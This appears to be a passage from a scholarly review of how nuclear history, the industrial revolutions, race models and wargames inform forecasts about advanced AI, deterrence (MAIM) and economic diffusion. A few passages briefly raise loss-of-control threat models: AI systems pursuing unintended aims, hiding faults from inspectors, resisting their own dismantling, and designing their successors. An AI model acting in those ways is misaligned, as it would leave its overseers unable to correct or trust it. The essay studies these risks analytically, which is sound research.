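*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the most detailed of these case studies and examines the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

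One obstacle was that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until much later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were Washington's ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its research progress. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspection was a related obstacle, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb program would also have learned where to attack the Soviet Union.

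Zaidi and Dafoe list further causes. Many officials in Washington only weakly supported the idea. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of control. The two governments were also quarreling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for failure, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

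This makes it hard to draw a single lesson. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that rivals will reject a plan that entrenches one country's lead. But if Stalin would have refused every plan, the case is not evidence that a fairer one would have succeeded. In a blog post on the same episode, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei suggests instead that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a single monopoly, but is unsure which lessons matter most.

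Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem of having a single case, which they label "n=1". Because one large shock could have changed the result, they advise readers to rely less on the outcome than on how officials took in information, formed beliefs and made plans. This approach is close to process tracing, and it produces claims that a referee can check in the archives. Claims about the Soviet side are harder to check because historians have written much less about it.

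The inspection problem shows how to apply one of these mechanisms to AI. An author would have to ask whether a government could let foreigners inspect its AI projects without revealing its secrets. Some proposals suggest that it might, for example by having AI systems examine a data center and report only whether it was complying. Other evidence suggests that it might not. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty told two similar-looking missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but they note that experts agree on no comparable test for a dangerous AI system. The problem that contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan may or may not exist for AI, and engineers are better placed than historians to find out.

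Zaidi and Dafoe list many other differences, including the destruction of two cities, which gave the public a vivid example of the danger. They say of the historical episodes they consider, "None of them offer a clean analogy." Even experts at the time misread the technology. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi reports that David Lilienthal, who helped write the American proposal that preceded Baruch's, later thought he and other experts had been wrong about what atomic energy would become.

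### Szilard, Los Alamos and secrecy

Two other studies in Hatz's review concern secrecy, which is a better subject for comparison because keeping a secret is a human task in both cases. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. She found that his success was limited or ambiguous. His efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

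Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the American bomb, despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that the main ideas behind powerful AI would also leak, and that rival teams would stay close behind the leader. Because the leader would have little time to spare, Ord rejects postponing safety research until just before someone builds such a system.

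Ord's inference about leaks is one of the stronger uses of nuclear history. Large projects employ many people who know things rivals want to know, and some of those employees will pass them on. Trying to restore secrecy can also reveal information. The first edition of an official American account of the bomb mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford, and the second edition left it out. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

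The nuclear case gives weaker support for the claim that leaked ideas produce close rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, although its spies had been supplying information since the war. In 1946 its engineers were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Advanced chips might play the same role as uranium in AI, slowing down a rival that already has the ideas. A four-year lead would also be huge in AI, because at the doubling rate that METR found, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows by a factor of 128 in 49 months. But a rival who steals a finished AI model gets a working copy as well as the ideas, which was not possible with a reactor.

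### A concept carried over from deterrence

The best-known application of nuclear strategy to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states expect rivals to sabotage any project that might give one country control of a superintelligence.

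Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to fear a state that leads in developing superintelligence. If that state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project, and they have the means, because the largest data centers are hard to hide or defend. On this argument, a state that foresees this will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They also borrow measures from nuclear strategy to keep the standoff stable. They propose that governments build large data centers in remote areas, as they once placed missile silos away from cities, and that states agree not to fortify their AI projects, as the superpowers limited missile defenses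 by treaty in 1972.

Critics have challenged the parallel on several grounds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He writes that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, points out that a state can build a bomb and never use it. But for people who fear loss of control, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so no state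 could safely hold one in reserve.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the parallel with MAD is "pedagogical" and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. They write that MAIM works by preemption, so it needs neither guaranteed retaliation nor certainty about who carried out an attack. They accept that poor visibility could cause states to attack too early, but think any race to superintelligence has that problem. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

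This reply answers the charge that MAIM is a bad copy of MAD. But if the parallel is only a teaching aid, then the absence of nuclear war since 1945, whatever caused it, is not evidence that MAIM would work. Both superpowers also kept building more destructive weapons and adding warheads to their missiles under MAD, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. This contradicts the earlier suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM could slow the arrival of superintelligence much as MAD restrained the nuclear arms race.

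The relevant history for a theory of preemption is the record of attacks on weapons programs. Hendrycks and Khoja mention American action against Iran's nuclear program, and the original paper mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. These cases show that states do sabotage programs they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

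In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney does not rest the argument on the nuclear comparison. He estimates a probability of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, about 60% that China would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and about 60% that the United States would then back down. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the probability of the whole chain is about 25%. The figures are his own judgments, but a reader can see which step to dispute. Nuclear history is relevant mainly to the second step, whether a state in China's position would attack.

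### Will a state about to be overtaken attack first?

This is the old claim about preventive war, applied to a technology. The nuclear age offers two obvious cases. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was about to lose its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In the early 1960s it faced the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that officials seriously considered crippling the Chinese program. The United States attacked neither the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, nor China, which tested one in 1964.

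If these are fair instances, they are strong evidence against the unqualified claim. If such states attacked 90% of the time, the chance of seeing no attack in two independent cases would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they attacked 30% of the time, the chance would be 49%, and if they attacked 10% of the time, 81%. Two peaceful cases therefore make it very unlikely that such states usually attack, but they hardly help us choose between 10% and 30%, and even a 10% chance of war over superintelligence would be alarming.

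The Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs may not be fair instances of the claim, which concerns leaders who fear decline. Zaidi and Dafoe show that American officials in the 1940s were confident in their lead. One war plan assumed the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. Several generals and writers did call for a preventive attack, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell by some accounts. But the government knew little about where to aim and had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. The public was tired of war, and planners expected the Soviet Union to respond by invading Western Europe. China's program fits the theory even less well, since one Chinese bomb would not have put China ahead of the United States.

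The roles also differ. In both nuclear cases the leading state considered attacking, whereas in MAIM's main example China is behind and attacks to stop the United States from pulling away. The closest nuclear parallel is the Soviet Union before 1949, which did not attack the United States. Stalin thought he could catch up, or make up for the bomb with larger conventional forces. Delaney similarly suggests that China might hold back because it is confident it can follow closely behind.

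In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) overlooks some of this difficulty. He compares the present with the years of the American nuclear monopoly because American companies had models for finding and exploiting software flaws that China could not yet match. He fears that China will act first by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there instead of invading. During the American nuclear monopoly, however, the weaker side waited. Ferguson answers that Truman's government restrained itself and that today's American leaders show far less sign of doing so. His prediction thus depends on a difference between the two periods, and he needs evidence about current American and Chinese policy to support it. The comparison better supports his main recommendation, early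 arms control talks, because the superpowers took so long to begin theirs.

The table compares the two nuclear cases with AI on four features that could affect a decision to attack.

| Feature | American monopoly, 1945–1949 | China's program before 1964 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Washington knew little about Soviet progress or facilities | Satellites photographed the test site before the first test | Data centers are visible, but progress inside them is hard to judge |
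| Speed | Four years from the first American test to the first Soviet one | About nine years from the decision to build a bomb to the first test | Leads of months, with a possible acceleration if AI automates AI research |
| Private ownership | Governments controlled the programs | The state controlled the program | Companies build most leading systems |
| Breadth of use | Mainly a weapon | Mainly a weapon | Civilian and military use across the economy |

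Poor information about the Soviet nuclear program encouraged inaction in the 1940s, because officials who underestimated the program saw no emergency. Poor information could instead prompt action by a government that fears a sudden breakthrough and assumes the worst. The Soviet case shows that ignorance can delay a decision, but it doesn't show that this is the usual effect.

Speed matters because leaders need time to notice a threat and prepare an attack. If AI research accelerates over a few weeks, a rival might find out too late. If progress stays gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, leaders may never reach a point where waiting looks fatal. An attack seems most likely at speeds between these extremes, and we can't tell from the nuclear record where AI will fall.

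Private ownership creates a problem that Truman and Stalin did not have. A government may be unable to promise that its companies will stop, and a rival could mistake a commercial project for a national bid for dominance. Weak security at companies also lets the rival try to steal the model instead of going to war. The Soviet Union stole nuclear secrets even from a military program.

Because AI has so many uses, an attack on a data center could interrupt ordinary businesses and look like an attack on the whole economy. This makes retaliation more likely, which should discourage attackers. AI's many uses also make falling behind more damaging, because a state could fall behind in every industry at once.

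Another difference is that neither the Soviet Union before 1949 nor China before 1964 could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both can today. The United States held back even then, and a state that faces nuclear retaliation has a stronger reason to do so. However, American leaders expected their country to survive the Soviet Union or China acquiring nuclear weapons, while a government that expects superintelligence to end its independence might accept far greater risks. These cases support the claim that states consider preventive attacks on a rival's technology and sometimes decide against them, but an author who argues that China or the United States will attack needs evidence about what their leaders believe now.

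### Claims about states and claims about machines

These comparisons all concern the behavior of governments and their officials, who bargain over inspections, keep or leak secrets, and decide whether to attack, as they did in the 1940s. Nuclear history can inform a claim about AI when the claim is actually about such behavior.

The nuclear record contains no case of a machine resisting its makers, because bombs do not pursue aims. A bomb may explode by accident, and a false alarm may lead people to launch one, but a bomb does not hide faults from inspectors or act to prevent its own dismantling. The nuclear record therefore does not support the claims that AI systems will pursue unintended aims and that people will be unable to correct them. It does not count against those claims either, because eighty years of control over nuclear weapons is not evidence that people can control a system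 that plans.

Even the closest nuclear episode differs greatly from the case of superintelligence. Before the first test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. The episode is evidence of how scientists weighed a small chance of destroying everything, but they were reassured by physics they could calculate, and nobody has equations for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

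Many arguments about AI combine both kinds of claim. Hendrycks and his co-authors say rivals will sabotage an AI project partly because they fear its makers will lose control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also say that loss of control is highly likely if people let AI systems design their successors at full speed. Cases of sabotage and preventive war can help a referee judge how governments respond to such a fear, but the referee needs evidence about AI systems to judge whether the fear is justified.

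## Do the industrial revolutions supply the missing case?

Nuclear weapons have one main use, while companies already use AI for work as different as accounting and drug design. Many scholars therefore compare AI with steam power or electricity instead. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that improve over time and find uses across most of the economy. (Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the name of OpenAI's models.)

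The comparison also suits the standards of IR better. Nuclear weapons arrived only once, but historians usually count three industrial revolutions, based on steam and mechanized factories from the late eighteenth century, electricity and chemicals from the late nineteenth, and computers in the late twentieth. Some countries rose during these periods and others that looked just as promising did not, so a researcher can compare them and ask what made the difference.

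### Two explanations of who rises

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and an article of the same year in *International Studies Quarterly*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses case studies of the industrial revolutions and statistical analysis to explain why some states adapted to new technologies better than others.

He argues against an older explanation based on leading sectors, the new and fast-growing industries that form around a breakthrough. On that view, as Ding (2021) summarized it in his doctoral thesis, a country overtakes its rivals by dominating innovation in those industries and collecting monopoly profits. His own explanation gives more weight to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. It also fits into a row of arrows of the kind Van Evera recommends:

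new general-purpose technology → many engineers able to apply it → use across the economy → faster productivity growth → the country overtakes its rivals

Because the two explanations have different observable implications, a researcher can test them against each other in the same country.

| Question | Leading sectors | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| When do the gains come? | Soon after the breakthrough | After decades |
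| Where do they appear? | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| What puts a country ahead? | Inventing first and keeping rivals out | Adopting widely |
| Which skills matter most? | Those of leading scientists and inventors | Those of ordinary engineers |

Ding attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to the spread of mechanization through many industries. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and trade associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

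The United States overtook Britain in the second industrial revolution, though a leading-sector theorist would expect Germany to have pulled ahead because it had the most celebrated chemists. Ding credits the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let American factories in many industries produce more per worker.

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because many people in the 1980s expected its economy to overtake America's, and it did not. At the time, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors. But computers spread more widely in the United States, where universities were training large numbers of computer scientists, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

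### How well the evidence holds up

The journal *Asia Policy* invited other scholars to review the book. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) praise several features that a referee would also look for. Ding tests his theory against a serious rival theory and includes a country that failed to rise. He adds a statistical chapter on whether countries with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. Wei and Solingen think the case studies establish the theory's internal validity, while the statistics test whether it generalizes beyond the great powers. The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations, so scholars in the field accept this kind of evidence.

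However, the statistics support only one part of the theory, the step from skills to adoption. No dataset could provide much evidence for the last step, because great powers have rarely overtaken one another, so the evidence for it comes from three cases. If a worthless theory had an even chance of fitting each case, it would fit all three one time in eight. Wei and Solingen also describe the historical chapters as a foundation for building the theory, and cases used to build a theory cannot fully test it.

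They also want to know in advance which kinds of training work. Ding concedes that he does not specify this, since night lectures worked in one century and computer science degrees in another. He replies that both served the same function of broadening the supply of engineering knowledge. That may be true, but if researchers recognize good training only by the diffusion that follows it, the first half of the theory becomes circular.

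Kang's simpler explanation for Japan is that it had too few people. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. But Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American income per person its economy would have been only about 43% as large. The two figures therefore cannot use the same prices, and the 71% figure probably reflects the strong yen of those years. This makes Kang's objection stronger than Ding allows, at least on the question of who had the larger economy. Ding is more interested in productivity, and population does not explain why American productivity pulled away from Japan's.

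The theory's weak point for policymakers is that nobody can be sure a technology is general-purpose until it has spread, which is why Drezner calls the theory "purely retrospective". If green energy turned out to have more uses than AI, governments might need different institutions. Ding points to attempts to identify general-purpose technologies earlier, such as Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Earlier identification would at least let a researcher write down a prediction before knowing the outcome.

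Ding has made one such prediction himself: he thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, because it has more software engineers throughout its economy and its companies adopt digital tools more readily. He considers American officials too worried about leaks of cutting-edge inventions and warns against turning away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers. If China spread AI faster and then overtook the United States, his prediction would be wrong, but the outcome would be further evidence for his theory. It would count against the theory if China overtook the United States while still lagging in adoption.

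### Electricity and military power

Ding's book concerns economic power. He and Allan Dafoe consider whether armies follow the same pattern in *Engines of Power* (2021), which the *European Journal of International Security* later published. They observe that theories of military innovation concentrate on fairly narrow inventions, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, and neglect technologies like electricity.

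Ding and Dafoe's case study of electricity suggests that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly, late and often indirectly. Some uses were obviously military, such as searchlights and electrical systems on warships. But electricity also made the factories that supplied the armed forces more productive. An observer who looked only for electrical weapons would have missed much of the effect. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and they expect AI to do the same.

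This is better evidence than the nuclear record for the argument that AI will change the balance of power, since AI resembles electricity in its range of uses. It also counts against the idea that one breakthrough will quickly give a state a decisive advantage. But a single case study cannot show how long the delay will be for another technology, and an AI system that finds flaws in an enemy's software could be useful in war long before it changes manufacturing.

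### Why two computer scientists expect slow change

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the most developed argument from this history for expecting slow change. They count electricity as a normal technology too, and expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades.

They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes at most those of the first stage. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gave language models as an example of a capability, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps with AI as early adoption. The last stage can be the slowest, as the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 for the electrification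 of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory so that each machine had its own motor, which took decades.

A later guide to the essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it for anything important. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

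### The adoption figures for 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on what the researchers count. The investor Benaich (2026) compares several in *AI adoption in 2026*. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, whose results appear in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

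| Source | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of US businesses, September–October 2026 |
| Ramp, a payments company | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% of US businesses in its sample, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Active use, according to executives | 69% of firms, early 2026 |
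| McKinsey | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten respondents, May–June 2026 |

The Census figure is the best guide to ordinary American businesses, most of which are small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported Ramp's result as showing that more than half of all businesses used AI, but Ramp's sample does not cover the whole economy.

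AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. In the Census survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% less than eleven months later. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 70% in the spring of 2032, between nine and ten years after the release of ChatGPT. Businesses aren't households, and someone who asked a chatbot one question in two weeks counts as a user, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes the speed partly to ease of use and to the digital equipment people already own. Anthropic sells AI, but both explanations are reasonable.

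Measured by its effects, AI looks much more like electricity. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of the businesses in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

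Capability has grown much faster than these effects. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized Google for not releasing the code or the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their framework allows for this, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their 2025 statement that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself has held up less well, because coding agents now do a growing share of AI research.

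So the economic data fit both their thesis and its main rival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that history would lead us to expect a delay even from a technology that ends up transforming the economy. Suppose a scholar thinks that figures this modest were 90% likely by now if AI will take forty years to transform the economy, and 70% likely if it will take ten. If the scholar began undecided between the two, the figures would raise the probability of forty years only from 50% to 56%. Figures from the early 2030s should be more informative.

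### The industrial revolution as a change of regime

Other researchers draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They focus less on how slowly steam engines spread than on what happened to economic growth afterwards. The table gives approximate growth rates for the world economy, with figures up to 1913 following the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Period | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
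|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 230 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 77 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Recent decades | 3% | 23 years |
| Another tenfold acceleration | 30% | Under 3 years |

An economist in 1820 who projected the growth of the previous three centuries would have expected the world economy to be 1.7 times as large by 2000, but it was about fifty times as large. The projection would have failed because the forces that produced growth had changed.

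*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) asks whether AI could cause another acceleration of about the same size. The argument depends on increasing returns to scale. If a country doubles its workers and machines but learns nothing new, its output roughly doubles. But more people also have more ideas, and many people can use the same idea, so output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed a larger population, which had more ideas and produced more. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do most human work would restore it, because a company can turn extra output into extra AI workers by buying chips.

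Suppose the growth rate rises by a fifth each time the economy doubles. If the first doubling takes 23 years, the next takes 19 and the one after that 16. These intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 140 years. No real economy can become infinitely large, so something, such as a shortage of energy or land, must eventually stop the process. The dispute is over whether that happens before growth becomes explosive or long after.

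One possible brake is the work that AI cannot do. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a project *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating half the work makes the project about twice as fast. Automating 90% makes it about nine times as fast, and automating 99% about fifty times. Most of the gain comes when little work remains for people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people's share to stay large, because regulation and coordination slow many kinds of work, and better models do not remove those delays. For someone who expects AI to take over nearly all the work, the small effects of 2026 are not evidence that later effects will be small.

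Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and argue that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They think such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it would be unwarranted. This modest conclusion leaves open whether AI will be able to replace labor that broadly.

The first acceleration, the largest change of regime in modern economic history, also looked quite gradual to people at the time. Growth took most of a century to rise from 0.3% to 2%. The IMF (2025) observes that information technology raised productivity faster and by more than steam did in its early years, and that British wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose.

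### Choosing a reference class

Both camps compare AI with a reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new one is. They disagree about which class AI belongs to, and Laplace's rule shows how much that choice affects the estimated probability of a tenfold acceleration of world growth.

| Reference class | Accelerations | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computers | 0 of 2 | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
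| Steam, electricity and computers | 1 of 3 | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| The shifts to farming and to industry | 2 of 2 | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |

Nobody should use these numbers as forecasts. With so few cases, they depend mostly on the rule's starting assumption, and crediting steam alone with the acceleration after 1820 is generous. The estimate triples when the forecaster chooses a different list of cases, even with no new evidence about AI.

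Each list also has a flaw that a referee would recognize. The third includes the shifts to farming and to industry because growth accelerated, so it repeats the mistake of studying war by looking only at wars. The first two are open to Drezner's objection, since people usually call a technology general-purpose only after watching it spread at its own pace, and they might not have thought to include one that spread in a completely different way.

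As with nuclear analogies, a forecaster does better to ask what caused the past outcome and whether the same cause is present now. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and engineers had to learn a new trade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that diagnostic AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Better AI might shorten the training and help with the integration, but a regulator may still want to follow patients for a year. By contrast, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. An author who separates the causes of delay can make different predictions for different industries, and other researchers can check them.

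### The assumption that people do the adopting

In all three industrial revolutions, people decided whether to use the new machines and had to learn how, which is why engineers matter so much in Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be fundamentally different, because it can replace the workers whose skills limited the adoption of earlier technologies. If AI systems could redesign a factory or retrain its staff, a country with few engineers might adopt them as quickly as one with many. We can't learn from Ding's cases whether that will happen, because none of the technologies in them could do this work.

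Self-improvement raises a similar problem. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from inventions that make research itself more efficient, such as the microscope. AI may be both. But people had to use the microscope to make discoveries, whereas AI may eventually design its own successors. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that makes the limits Kapoor and Narayanan describe irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of these limits lie outside the technology, so AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

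The industrial record is good evidence about how companies adopt tools and how the balance of power shifts as a result. It is relevant to the premise that AI will be important enough to change world politics, and it suggests that the change will take longer than the technology's makers expect. It is much less relevant to loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue separately that people can control advanced AI, and say that a reader may accept their economic argument without accepting that one. They also note that someone who misuses AI does not have to wait for organizations to adopt it, and neither would a system pursuing its own aims.

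## What evidence can be produced when no case exists?

Nuclear and industrial history contain cases of states racing, spying and adapting, but no case of people losing control of a superintelligence. A researcher who wants more than an analogy has to produce new evidence. Political scientists do this by building mathematical models, running wargames, showing people invented scenarios, surveying experts, and reasoning about what would follow if one fact were different. A referee will ask about the external validity of each method, meaning whether its results would hold in a real crisis over AI.

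### A model of an AI race

Many people worry that competition will make AI developers careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a game with exact rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down.
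- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore cuts corners whenever

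s − 0.2 > s × (1 − e), or s > 0.2 ÷ e

The leader knows this, so it sets its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ *e*. At an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

Armstrong and his co-authors then treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and a maximum, and compare three assumptions about what the teams know. If the maximum is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

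| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more rivals and more hostility make the race more dangerous, as most readers would expect. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge, because a team that doesn't know where it stands takes more care than one that knows a rival is close behind. Arms control negotiators usually want rivals to know more about each other, so they have reason to examine how the model reaches this result.

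A referee would object that the percentages do not describe a real race. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory, and several conclusions depend on the model's assumptions that only one team can win, that all teams agree about the danger, that they cannot make a deal and, above all, that every precaution slows a team down. If precautions slowed a team only half as much, its score would be *c* − 0.5*s*. By the same reasoning, the leader in the two-team example could then double its safety level at an enmity of 1, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. If precautions slowed a team a fifth as much, the chance would fall to zero. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, which has different assumptions, spending on safety can even increase the risk.

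Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and list ways to refine it, but they think it still gives useful insights. That is a fair defense of a conditional claim, such as "if precautions slow development and rivals are hostile, a narrow lead is dangerous". Researchers can also use such a claim to decide what to measure. AI companies could record how many weeks their safety tests add to a release, which would be evidence about the most important assumption here, that precautions slow development.

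### Wargames

The teams in a model are assumed to calculate perfectly, but real leaders misread each other and argue with their advisers. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. They define a wargame as having human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and consequences that follow from the players' actions. It need not involve war. *International Security* has published such research, including Pauly's 2018 article on wargames and nuclear restraint.

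Proponents of wargaming argue that it has high ecological validity, the degree to which people behave in a test as they would in real life. Players face opponents who react, and they must deal with the results of their earlier decisions. The players can also be officials or officers instead of members of the public. Slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on arms control, likewise note that wargames, unlike surveys, capture strategic interaction.

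The best-documented wargame about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among projects that lead toward more advanced AI. It may keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a roll also helps decide whether that AI is safe.

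Companies in the games nearly always raced when their research was public. The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team, while American companies more often deceived their government. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, much as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement.

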